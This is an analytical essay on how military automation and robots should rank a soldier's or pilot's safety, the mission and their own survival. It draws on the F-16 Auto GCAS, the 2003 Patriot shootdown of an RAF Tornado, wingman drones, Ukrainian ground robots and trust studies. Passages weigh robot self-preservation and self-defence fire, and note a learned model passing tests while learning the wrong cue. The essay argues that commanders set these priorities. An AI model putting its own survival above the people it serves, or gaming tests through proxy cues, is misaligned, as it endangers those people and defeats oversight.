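Saving pilots is only the third priority of a system built to save them, because pilots can switch it off. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the FAA VAIL project, explains that pilots will switch it off if it constantly interrupts them, and that needless recoveries can distract or disorient them. Suppose an early trigger would save 99 of every 100 aircraft heading for the ground, and a late one 95. If the early trigger annoyed pilots so much that they turned it off on half their flights, it would save only about 50. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise put preventing needless activations above recovering the aircraft.

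"Do not interfere" became usable only when test pilots turned it into a number. In 1997, as Suplisson describes, they flew an F-16 towards the ground and triggered an automatic recovery themselves, at lower and lower heights, for as long as they felt comfortable. After each run they rated their anxiety. Recoveries were needless if they began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the manoeuvre would still work, and welcome if they began later. The F-16's software therefore acts only within those 1.5 seconds. Suplisson notes that larger aircraft would need their own tests, and a ground robot certainly would too.

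The recovery must also be forceful enough, because a pilot who sees a gentle one may conclude that he could have waited longer and done it himself. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) therefore require that the aircraft's closest approach to the ground equal the buffer and that at least one control be at its limit until that point. They take "do no harm" to mean that the manoeuvre must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and that the pilot must be able to intervene.

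The Air Force can rank the criteria in this order without valuing a mission above a pilot's life, because an alert pilot can avoid the ground without help, and leaving him alone until the last seconds barely reduces his safety. The ranking is not strict, since every takeover interferes with the pilot and a strict ranking would prevent the software from ever acting. The 1.5 seconds serve as a tolerance. The pilot's freedom comes first until that line, when the software may take over.

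### Saves and accidents

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who blacked out during a hard manoeuvre and woke after the system had begun the recovery, in time to pull up harder himself. The number of saves is plausible, although the company helped develop the system and counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone. Suplisson's 14-year count includes 17 preventable F-16 losses, or about 1.2 a year, which is close to the rate of 12 saves in roughly 12 years.

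The FAA VAIL project says that F-16s had no accidents of this type in the eight years after the system's installation. U.S. Air Force investigators found that a pilot who died in the Middle East in December 2014 flew into the ground because he did not notice he was descending. The Air Force attributed another fatal crash, in April 2018, to a display pilot's blackout. The system is meant to prevent such accidents, but these two count against it only if it was installed and working on those aircraft.

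Other accidents show that Auto GCAS depends on the aircraft's other systems. In 2023 an F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that essential systems, including navigation and Auto GCAS, began to fail in less than 30 seconds. Taiwan had not yet fitted Auto GCAS when it lost an F-16V and its pilot in January 2026. According to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former instructor warned against blaming the missing system, because a failed mission computer would have disabled it anyway. Taiwan's air force has said that a computer failure could have caused the crash.

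The same article describes a Taiwanese pilot who blacked out in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before his wingman's radio calls woke him. The system could have helped him. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which slowed the upgrade, and Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) gives a deadline of the end of 2028 for the whole fleet. The system is also spreading to other aircraft and countries. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports plans to install it on two Navy types. Israel has ordered it for its F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Another American F-16 crashed in Germany on 22 September 2026, but Air Force Times' *F-16 fighter jet crashes at US air base in western Germany* (2026) gave no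 cause, so the crash is not yet evidence for or against the system.

### Where the comparison with a ground robot stops

If an F-16 hits the ground, the pilot, the aircraft and usually the mission are lost together. The software that prevents these crashes has to choose when to act, but it never has to give up one of the three for another. The armoured robot, however, gives up time at every door, and the delay may harm someone else.

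The ground also stays where the map shows it, whereas a gunman moves, hides from the drone and may work out what makes the robot turn back. The F-16's software performs one simple task for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot. A robot that carries a wounded man home for 12 kilometres may have to weigh his safety against something else many times on the way.

Auto GCAS and a ground robot differ most in the effect of doing nothing when the software is unsure. Auto GCAS does nothing in that case, which is usually safe because a pilot is usually flying the aircraft. But if a ground robot does nothing beside an unconscious soldier, he stays where he is. "Do no harm" is still a good first rule for such a robot, but its designers have to treat waiting as a possible harm.

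Armies could borrow the method Auto GCAS's designers used to keep their system from becoming a nuisance. Soldiers could walk through a mock search while the software offered armour at different levels of danger, and say at each door whether the wait seemed worthwhile. Their answers would show how low the danger must be before they find the robot a nuisance, but not how much danger a commander should accept, because soldiers in a mock search don't face a real gunman.

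### When sensors disagree or the link drops

Suppose the drone's data indicate a 4% chance of a gunman, while a heat sensor on the armoured robot indicates 40%. With a 10% threshold, the software will advise the soldier to go in if it uses the drone's figure and to wait if it uses the heat sensor's. An unnecessary wait lasts 15 seconds, while going in when there is a gunman carries an 8% risk of death, so the software should normally use the higher figure. But if it always does, a single faulty sensor can send the armoured robot to every door, and soldiers will start to ignore the advice. The software therefore needs a way to exclude a sensor that keeps raising false alarms, and it should notify the soldier when it does.

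If the software cannot make an estimate, it should display a message that it has no advice, because a soldier who has been warned at every dangerous door may take a blank screen to mean that the building is clear. The South Korean crash suggests that the robot's ability to stop safely, or to keep driving a casualty home, should not depend on the parts most likely to have broken. A backup that shares its power supply or computer with the main system can fail at the same moment.

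Losing the radio link is a different problem, because the robot may be working perfectly and lack only its instructions. No single default response suits every journey, so the default should depend on the robot's task.

| Task when the link drops | Reasonable default | A reason to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying supplies out | Wait briefly, then return | The position will run out of ammunition before another robot arrives |
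| Going to fetch a casualty | Continue on the planned route | Scouts have found mines on the route |
| Bringing a casualty home | Continue home | The enemy has taken ground along the way |
| Shielding a soldier at a door | Finish the entry and stay with him | The soldier sends it away by voice or hand signal |

A short wait lets the robot continue its mission after a brief interruption, but a stationary robot is an easy target. An enemy with a jammer can also trigger these defaults on purpose. If supply robots always turn back when they lose the link, one jammer can cut off a position's supplies without destroying any robots. The commander can have robots continue on routes where he expects jamming, and accept that he will lose more robots.

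### Who may change a setting

The software can enforce the division of authority between the armed service and the commander. The service would lock the weight given to a soldier's life and the highest risk permitted. The commander would set the operation's risk cap and deadline, and what the robot does if it loses its communications link. The soldier could call for armour at any door, whatever the software advised, because the delay is usually short and he is the one in danger.

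Suppose the squad leader hears that the convoy is under fire and wants to raise the cap from 1% to 2%. If his commander is allowed to approve 2%, the squad leader can radio him for a decision. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the squad leader has only the permissions his commander gave him beforehand, which might include using 2% once the convoy comes under attack. The higher cap should expire when the search ends.

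An F-16 pilot who overrides Auto GCAS mostly puts himself at risk, as does a soldier who decides to walk in without armour. A squad leader who switches the armour off for someone else accepts a risk on that person's behalf. The software should show him the new threshold in minutes per life before he confirms it, and record it with his name.

A software update can change the robot's priorities even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose an update lowers the drone's readings by a third. A building that used to read 12% now reads 8%, below the 10% threshold, so the soldier walks in without armour. An update that shifts the readings should therefore need the same approval as a new threshold.

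### Priorities in a learned model

To use any of the four forms, an engineer must be able to write the priority order into the program as a calculation. A learned model, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on examples. An army might use one to recognise people in camera images, or to turn a spoken order into a plan. An engineer can put "protect your partner before the mission" into the model's instructions, or reward the model in training for protecting its partner first. Either makes protective behaviour more likely, but the computer does not have to follow the instruction in the way it has to execute a line of code that makes the robot wait when the risk exceeds 1%.

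The model may also have learned something slightly different from what its trainers intended. If the wounded soldier in every exercise shouted, the model may have learned to respond to shouting rather than to injury. It would then pass those exercises but fail to stop for an unconscious soldier.

An ordinary program can check the model's commands before they reach the motors. Altunkaya and Özkol use this kind of check in their ground collision design for the F-16, though their system has no learned model. They define a function that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the aircraft's height above the ground minus a buffer. The software allows only commands that keep the function at or above zero, so it corrects the pilot only when the aircraft is close to the ground. The method succeeded in 849 of 850 simulated dives. It has a mathematical safety proof,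 but such a proof applies to the real aircraft only as far as the equations describe it correctly.

A check like this can enforce limits on things the robot measures directly. It can hold the robot below a set speed when people are near, or stop it from moving more than 50 metres from its partner without an order. A limit on the partner's risk is harder to enforce, because the check needs an estimate of the danger, and that estimate may come from another learned model. If the model that processes the drone's images puts the chance of a gunman in a building at 0.2% when it is really 40%, the plan will pass the check and the soldier will go in without armour.

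## How much the robot should protect itself

The rulebook for the building search ranked protecting the armoured robot last, below the soldier's safety and the deadline. Asimov's third law also put the robot's survival last. The roboticist Arkin goes further in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, arguing that armed autonomous vehicles do not need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all", and that a commanding officer can sacrifice them without reservation when the situation calls for it.

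### Holding fire

Arkin is mainly concerned with civilians. A soldier who cannot tell whether a man in a doorway is armed may shoot because he risks being killed if he waits. A robot has no life to lose, so it can hold fire until it has better information.

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes software that works this way. Its "ethical governor" sits between the robot's control program and its weapon. It allows a shot only if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, the law of war does not prohibit the shot and the rules of engagement require it. It then searches for a weapon and an aim that would hit the target with as little harm to civilians as possible. If the robot is too uncertain about the target, it can try to identify it better, for example by driving closer, although this makes the robot easier to hit. The researchers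 tested a prototype in simulation and acknowledged that, in most situations, the technology of the time could not identify targets accurately enough.

This is a convincing argument against letting a robot shoot to save itself. It applies much less to a robot that steers around a mine or waits under trees until a drone has gone, because those actions usually endanger nobody. Some caution of that kind is also desirable because a robot that is lost cannot protect soldiers later.

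### What a lost robot costs

Suppose the armoured robot can save its partner from a gunman only by driving into the line of fire, where the gunman will certainly destroy it. Ten sites remain to search. Assume, for illustration, that each site has a 0.3 chance of a threat, and that a soldier who meets one has a 0.05 chance of dying without the robot but would be safe with it.

cost of losing the robot = sites left unprotected × chance of a threat × chance of death if there is one

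That gives 10 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.15 expected deaths, so the commander should sacrifice the robot now only if doing so cuts the partner's risk of death by more than 15 percentage points. If a replacement arrives after two sites, the expected deaths fall to 0.03 and the threshold to 3 points. In this second case, the robot would help a partner who has a 10% chance of dying, but in the first it would not.

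Other changes to the invented case also move the threshold.

| Situation | Expected deaths from losing the robot | Spend it if the partner's risk falls by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sites left, no replacement | 0.15 | 15 points |
| Replacement arrives after two sites | 0.03 | 3 points |
| Ten sites left, but the robot has an even chance of surviving the rescue | 0.075 | 7.5 points |
| Ten sites left, but the enemy destroys one robot in four at each site anyway | 0.057 | about 6 points |
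| The commander stops the search until a replacement arrives | None, unless the delay costs lives | 0 |

In the fourth row, a robot is less worth saving because it is harder to keep alive. With a one-in-four chance of destruction at every site, it would protect soldiers at fewer than four of the ten sites on average, so losing it now gives up less future protection.

The formula does not include the robot's price. The price still matters if an expensive robot takes longer to replace, or if the army could have spent the money on something else that protects soldiers. But a commander who holds back a costly robot when he has a spare is putting his soldier at greater risk to save money.

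Like the calculation for the battalion's warning, this one adds up lives across people. Without the robot, each later soldier's risk of death rises by 1.5 percentage points, far less than the partner's 10. Anyone who compares claims one person at a time would therefore send the robot to the partner, even with ten sites left. The two methods agree if the same soldier has to search all ten sites. His chance of dying at one of them without the robot would be about 14%, so he has reason to want it kept for later.

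The robot cannot work out most of this information, so somebody has to enter how many sites remain, when a replacement will arrive and whether soldiers will go on without one. If the setting were based on a spare that had since broken down, the robot would risk itself too readily, so the maintenance team needs a way to correct the setting.

### The Patriot battery that fired in self-defence

The same reasoning can seem to justify letting a weapon use force to save itself, since an air defence battery destroyed by an enemy missile can no longer protect troops. In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery fired in self-defence and killed two British airmen.

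A Patriot battery shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies the objects its radar tracks, and its crew decides whether to fire. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the primary role of the battery involved was to protect ground troops from missile attack, but its rules of engagement also allowed it to defend itself.

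At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, two RAF Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, apparently coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

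The RAF's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. One was the criteria the Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. These were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, so a Tornado descending to land could match them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The identification system should have corrected the mistake. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, and a reply would have prevented the engagement. But the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit may have shown no warning. The battery could not check Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, though the aircraft might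 not have answered in Mode 1 either if its equipment had lost power.

The crew also had little outside help. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, points out that the other Tornado's identification system was working. If the crew had known the two were flying as a pair, they would have had a strong reason to doubt the symbol on the screen.

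The crew had to rely on their own judgement and had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little focus on false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The other three factors were the battery's rules of engagement, an aircraft route planned without regard to where the Patriot batteries were, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without a working identification system.

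### How much the self-defence rule contributed

The American investigation gave a narrower explanation, at least in public. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, the device that answers the query, and found that the crew had followed their rules and not been negligent. The British board also found that the crew had complied with the rules, but concluded that the rules were not robust enough to stop them from firing at a friendly aircraft.

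Misidentification was the larger cause. Four of the eight factors (the criteria, the missing codes, the poor communications and the faulty equipment) directly affected whether the battery could tell a Tornado from a missile. Had the crew identified the aircraft correctly, the self-defence rule would have done no harm. The rule allowed them to fire on a doubtful identification. If they had needed confirmation from headquarters, the delay alone would probably have saved the aircraft. Nobody can divide the blame into percentages, because correcting either the identification or the rule would probably have prevented the deaths.

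The rule made some sense, because a real missile might have killed some of the people operating the battery and could have left the ground troops without protection. Suppose, again with invented figures, that holding fire against a real missile would lead to four deaths on average, counting both the crew and the troops, and that firing by mistake would kill two people. Firing then saves lives on average only if the chance of a real missile is above one in three. If holding fire would lead to only one death, that chance must be above two in three. If the enemy can destroy only an empty machine that has a spare ready, holding fire would lead to no deaths, so firing is not justified unless the identification is certain.

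Arkin's principle is therefore sound for a robot with nobody aboard or nearby, but it needs an exception where people depend on the robot's survival. Even then, permission to shoot in self-defence should depend on whether the robot's means of identification are working. The Cove notes that the battery was allowed to fire at anything identified as hostile, although it lacked the equipment to see the whole situation. It recommends adjusting such permissions for isolated units. A robot's software could automatically withdraw permission to fire on crewed aircraft when its codes are missing or its data link is down.

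Requiring a person to approve the shot is not enough of a safeguard. The Cove cites a US Army finding that poorly trained operators and extensive automation can together make a system fully automated in practice. The designers of an armed robot should therefore not count a supervisor who has one minute to decide and no independent information as a check on its self-defence rule.

### Wingman drones

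Uncrewed aircraft can also take risks in a pilot's place. *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Military Times, 2026) describes the Air Force's wingman drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, as jet-powered, semi-autonomous aircraft that will fly with crewed fighters, extend the fighters' sensors and weapons, and take on risk that would otherwise fall to pilots.

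In June 2026 the Air Force ordered the first production models, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril. It expected to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by September the plan had grown to at least 500 by 2032. The drones are not yet in operational service. *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (45eNord.ca, 2026) reports that test flights of the General Atomics model stopped for a time in 2026 after one crashed. Testing has since resumed.

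An attritable drone is built to be reused but is cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it. The Air Force has not disclosed the value of the production contracts, so outsiders cannot use them to judge how cheap these drones are. Whether a loss is acceptable also depends on the size of the fleet. A squadron that loses a drone in the first week of a war may wait months for another if the fleet has only 150, spread across several bases. It could accept losses more readily if the fleet had 500 and the production line were still running.

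Even a scarce drone is worth losing if it could draw away a missile already heading for a pilot. Suppose losing the drone would leave him without one for eight more flights and add 0.5 percentage points to his risk of death on each, a total of 4 points. If the missile has a 40% chance of killing him, the drone should go. But if flying the drone ahead through heavy air defences would only cut his risk from 1% to 0.8%, and would probably destroy the drone, he is safer keeping it.

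The Air Force buys the software for these decisions separately from the aircraft. Six companies may compete to supply it, three have started work, and the Air Force plans to choose one main supplier by summer 2027. Military Times reports that a government-owned software architecture lets the Air Force move programs from one aircraft to another. Two identical drones could therefore protect themselves to different degrees if they ran different companies' software. The Air Force should specify when a drone must sacrifice itself to protect a pilot and test each program against those rules, or the supplier will in effect decide.

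### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine already loses robots in place of soldiers every day. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives the defence ministry's count of 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. The vast majority were supply runs. Units log each successful mission and earn points towards new equipment, so the total does not show how many robots failed to arrive.

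Other sources suggest many do fail. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, cites the commander of a robot unit near Kupiansk, where machines that once completed 12 to 15 missions now last three or four. War on the Rocks reports that one brigade lost two to five robots a day in 2025. An officer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said four out of five robots do not reach their destination in some conditions.

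Robot losses in Kupiansk are probably higher than average. If robots everywhere lasted only four missions, October's missions would have used up nearly 8,000. *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026), published in The Strategist, gives Ukraine's target for 2026 as 50,000 robots, or about 4,200 a month. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) reports that by late August the ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000, almost twice the number for all of 2025.

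Ukrainian units have largely accepted these losses. War on the Rocks explains that extra armour would make the robots heavier, hotter and more expensive, so Ukraine has favoured mobile machines that it can replace quickly. One commander quoted in The Strategist summed up the policy as "Metal goes first." The preference for quick replacement fits the calculation, in which each loss does less harm when the wait for a new robot is short.

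The wait for a working robot depends on repairs as well as factories. Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine bomb-disposal technician, argues in Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* that robots should be "expendable in extremis", so there is still reason to bring them back in ordinary circumstances. Ukrainian brigades have workshops of ten to twelve people that can repair robots within hours. Rivero warns that without such workshops, robots become single-use and units soon run out. American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan had to send broken robots back to Massachusetts. An army with local workshops could give the same robot a lower priority on self-preservation than an army without them.

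Russia's experience may show what happens when an army runs short of robots. Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026. The ministry says these losses force Russia to use more soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs, which puts more people at risk. The replacement calculation is meant to measure this added risk.

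The count is uncertain. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. The ministry checks its figures against video, but it is describing the effects of its own side's attacks, and it doesn't say how many Russian soldiers died on supply runs as a result. It is plausible that destroying the robots leads to more of these deaths, since the troops still need ammunition and food, but the size of the effect is unknown.

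Figures for the lives Ukraine's robots have saved need similar care. Rivero cites a General Staff report that robots have reduced casualties by up to 30%, but War on the Rocks says the 30% comes from a 2024 General Staff model, which estimated what systematic use could achieve in the units that robots support. A commander deciding how many robots a life is worth should not treat the 30% as a measured result.

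Some losses are easy to justify without such a figure. War on the Rocks describes a Ukrainian soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The enemy destroyed six robots on their way to him before a seventh carried him out on a 64-kilometre journey. When deciding whether to send the seventh, his commander had no reason to count the six already lost. If the soldier would otherwise have died and the robot had a one-in-seven chance of success, sending it saved 0.14 lives on average. In the invented case, with a replacement due after two sites, losing the robot would lead to 0.03 deaths on average. If it had been the last robot for ten sites, the expected lives saved and lost would have been nearly equal.

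A robot that holds ground should leave for scheduled maintenance but not to escape an attack, unless its commander has decided to give up the position. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes an armed robot that reportedly held a front-line position by itself for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. If it had withdrawn whenever a drone approached, soldiers would have had to take its place.

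### When the robot is carrying someone

Accounts differ on what share of evacuations robots carry out. War on the Rocks reports that robots now carry out all of the 3rd Assault Brigade's evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers from the battlefield. Soldiers from another unit, quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026), say robots carry out at most 0.3% of all medical evacuations. The second figure may include journeys far behind the front, where an ambulance can drive safely. London Business News' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) reports that one special operations unit's robots rescued 45 soldiers in the summer of 2026, but the unit did not say how many vehicles it used or lost.

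The robot's survival matters more once the casualty is aboard. Suppose that losing an empty robot leads to 0.03 expected deaths because soldiers must do without it at two sites. If a wounded passenger has a 60% chance of dying when the robot is destroyed, expected deaths rise to 0.63. The robot might reasonably take a fast road exposed to drones to reach him, but the same road could be a bad choice for the return trip, even if it saves an hour, unless the delay is more likely to kill him than the drones are.

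The software needs a separate self-preservation setting for each direction of the trip, because a single setting would be wrong for one of them. It also needs a reliable way to detect that someone is on the stretcher. A sensor that checks only weight could mistake 80 kilograms of ammunition for a man, so the crew who load the stretcher should confirm that a person is on it.

Designers can also try to make the passenger's survival less dependent on the robot's. Rivero describes an evacuation robot with an armoured capsule for the casualty, which survived repeated drone strikes and at least one mine blast. He also proposes sending several robots together, with one carrying the casualty and others jamming or shooting down drones. Designers should then give the escorts' own survival little priority. Because an incoming drone has nobody aboard, shooting at it raises less of a moral problem than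 the Patriot's shot, provided the escort can tell a drone from a crewed aircraft.

For now, operators make most of these decisions. War on the Rocks notes that most so-called autonomous robots follow a set route or avoid simple obstacles, while people make the important choices. That may change soon. UA.News reports that a Ukrainian robot travelled nearly 20 kilometres along a planned route without operator intervention, using cameras and sensors to detect obstacles. On such a run, the software decides whether to detour around a crater, and that decision should be different when the robot is carrying a casualty.

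### Why people spare robots

Operators may also protect a robot more than the calculation justifies. University of South Australia (2019) describes an experiment by James Wen, Mark Billinghurst and colleagues at the US Air Force Academy. Participants carried out simulated tasks with a robot that the researchers had either given human-like qualities or left as a plain machine. Teams whose robot had human-like qualities were 12% less likely to put it at risk of destruction. Instead, they took more personal risks and worked harder, and they achieved about as much overall.

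The university's summary does not give the number of participants or specify whether the 12% difference is relative or in percentage points. If teams sent the plain machine into 50 of 100 dangerous situations, they would have sent the personified one into 44 if the difference is relative, or 38 if it is in percentage points. Either reduction would matter to a soldier who has to take the robot's place. However, the simulation put nobody in real danger, and fear might make soldiers more willing to send the robot.

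A second experiment found a stronger reluctance. Space War's *Psychology* (2019) reports that Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and colleagues asked people whether they would sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured humans. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot or an obvious machine. The more human the robot seemed, the less willing people were to sacrifice it. After a story that described the robot as having feelings or thoughts, many said they would let the injured people suffer instead. The dilemma was imaginary and involved strangers, so a soldier might choose differently if the injured people were his friends. But the two studies' findings are consistent, and Paulus concluded that designers should not go too far in humanising robots.

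Nicknames alone do not seem to stop soldiers from using a robot. A reporter for DW watched a Ukrainian brigade near Kupiansk load its supply robots while Russian drones circled five kilometres away. The crew sent out one nicknamed "Dream" first and lost it. A face, a voice that expresses pain or a story about the robot's feelings seems more likely to make soldiers reluctant to use it, and a bomb-disposal or supply robot needs none of these.

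A soldier may hold a robot back because he is attached to it, or because he knows the next one is a week away. His commander can check which by seeing what he does when a spare is ready. If he still walks into a building ahead of the robot, he is probably protecting it out of attachment.

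## Telling soldiers what the robot will put first

A soldier who has seen a robot rescue a friend will probably expect it to rescue him too. If his commander has since set it to deliver blood before stopping for anyone, he could lie wounded on an open road, waiting for a robot that will drive past him. Someone has to tell him about the change before he sets out. But once he learns that the robot puts the mission ahead of him, he may trust it less and ignore its warnings.

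### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*More Than a Feeling* follows Lee and See in defining trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve his goals when the situation is uncertain and he is vulnerable. Kox and colleagues split a partner's trustworthiness into three parts, following a model from research on organisations. Ability is the partner's skill at the task. Benevolence is the belief that the partner cares about one's welfare. Integrity is the belief that it keeps to principles one accepts, such as honesty.

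A person can trust a robot's ability without trusting its priorities. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) gives the example of a passenger who trusts a self-driving car to find its way through a complex environment but doubts that it would value his life above other people's in an emergency.

"Benevolence" is an odd word for a machine, since a robot's priorities come from its designers and the commander who approved its settings. The soldier needs to know how far those people set the robot to protect him. Somebody can look that up, unlike whether a comrade cares about him.

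What a soldier leaves to the robot should match what it will do. On the blood run, he can rely on it to find the road but not to fetch him straight away. Experience can make him overlook that difference. According to *The Development of Overtrust*, people who repeatedly see a robot perform well come to trust it in general. Thirty smooth supply runs are good evidence that a robot can drive, but they don't show whether it would stop for a wounded man.

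Asking soldiers how much they trust the robot may not reveal the confusion. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, participants worked with a robot on a search task and then decided whether to trust it with two other tasks. Their self-reported trust was not enough to predict those decisions.

Evidence on benevolence is limited. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a review by Glikson and Woolley, which found that research on trust in AI had focused almost entirely on competence.

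### An error or a choice

In the most relevant experiment, a simulated patrol, Kox and colleagues compared a guide that endangered its partner by mistake with one that did so by choice. The 44 participants, nearly all Dutch students aged 18 to 28, each carried out two reconnaissance missions on a computer, one in a forest and one in a deserted village. They were told to search thoroughly and quickly and to stay close to a guide that could detect explosives. Half had a human soldier as their guide and half had a four-legged robot. A researcher in the next room steered the robot, though the students thought it was acting by itself.

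On each of a student's two missions, the guide first led the student safely around an explosive. Later, another went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. On one mission, the guide then admitted that it had given bad advice because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it explained that it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged the danger to the student. The researchers varied which explanation students heard first.

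The students rated the guide from 1 to 5 after the first success, after the explosion and after the explanation.

| Rating and explanation | After the first success | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
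| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting the error raised all three ratings and returned benevolence to its starting level. Explaining the choice raised only the ability rating. Integrity stayed about the same, and benevolence fell a further half point, a statistically significant drop. The students also liked the guide less when it had made a choice. They were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission, but a study this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

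Kox and colleagues expected students to judge a human guide more harshly for a choice and a robot more harshly for an error, but found no difference between the guides. This is weak evidence that soldiers would treat a real robot like a comrade, because both guides were figures on a screen that the students could hear but not answer.

The lower benevolence rating was also accurate, since the guide had put speed ahead of the student's safety. The forgiveness after the error is more worrying. The students had just learned that the guide's sensor could miss an explosive, and nobody had repaired it, yet they rated the guide's ability higher than before. Some of their comments suggest that they blamed the sensor rather than the guide that depended on it. A soldier who reasons this way could follow the robot onto a mine it failed to detect.

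Part of the difference between the explanations may come from their wording. Only the error explanation admitted fault, which may have worked as an apology. The guide also revealed its priorities only halfway through the mission, and the researchers suspect that this lack of openness helped keep its perceived integrity low. They expect people to react differently if they know the priorities beforehand, but they did not test this. Soldiers might be more understanding than students because their training may teach them to put the mission first.

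The study cannot show what people do when they think a robot is capable but doesn't care about them, because the students had no option to leave the guide or take another route.

### When the robot's intent is stated in advance

Joseph Lyons, who studies trust in machines for the US Air Force, has tested how hearing a robot's purpose in advance affects people's trust in it. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people watched a video of a robot guarding an entrance. The robot checked three visitors' credentials and used a non-lethal weapon on one of them, an actor. The researchers varied the robot's reliability and gave it one of four stated intents. Reliability affected both how trustworthy people found the robot and how willing they were to be vulnerable to it. Stated intent affected only how trustworthy they found it. According to *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, people who heard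 that the robot would sacrifice itself rated its benevolence and integrity higher than those who heard other intents.

Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, described a similar robot to 340 people recruited online. Participants trusted the robot more when its stated intent was benevolent than when its stated intent was to protect itself. The effect depended on how much authority the robot had to make decisions, and intent may matter most when the robot is free to act on it.

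Neither study put participants in danger beside the robot, and a robot that protects itself is different from one that puts the mission first. A soldier might accept that a robot will leave him to save twenty wounded comrades, but not that it will leave him to save itself. A commander who is willing to lose the robot should tell his soldiers so, because it is true and likely to reassure them. But he should not promise that the robot will shield them if its settings will often hold it back to save it for later sites.

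*Responsible (use of) AI* describes a hypothetical failure of such a promise, in which a rescue robot finds a victim and offers help, then drives past because it has no authority to leave its programmed route. A Ukrainian evacuation robot under remote control has even less freedom to decide, so its soldiers need to know the operator's orders, not what the robot's makers say it is for.

### Following advice from a robot that nobody trusts

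Soldiers who doubt a robot's values may still act on them. The cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study had worked in a simulated command post with an adviser that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The adviser was a robot with a human-like face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a dilemma set in an imaginary war, with five options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (scored 1) to the reverse (scored 5). They chose first without advice, then after written advice to minimise total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths, and finally after advice to minimise civilian deaths.

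The median choice went from 2 to 3 and back to 2. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first advice, 16 returned to their original answer and 14 ended with a different one. Every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered repeatedly without advice, so the study cannot show how much of the return was due to the second recommendation rather than to cadets reconsidering on their own.

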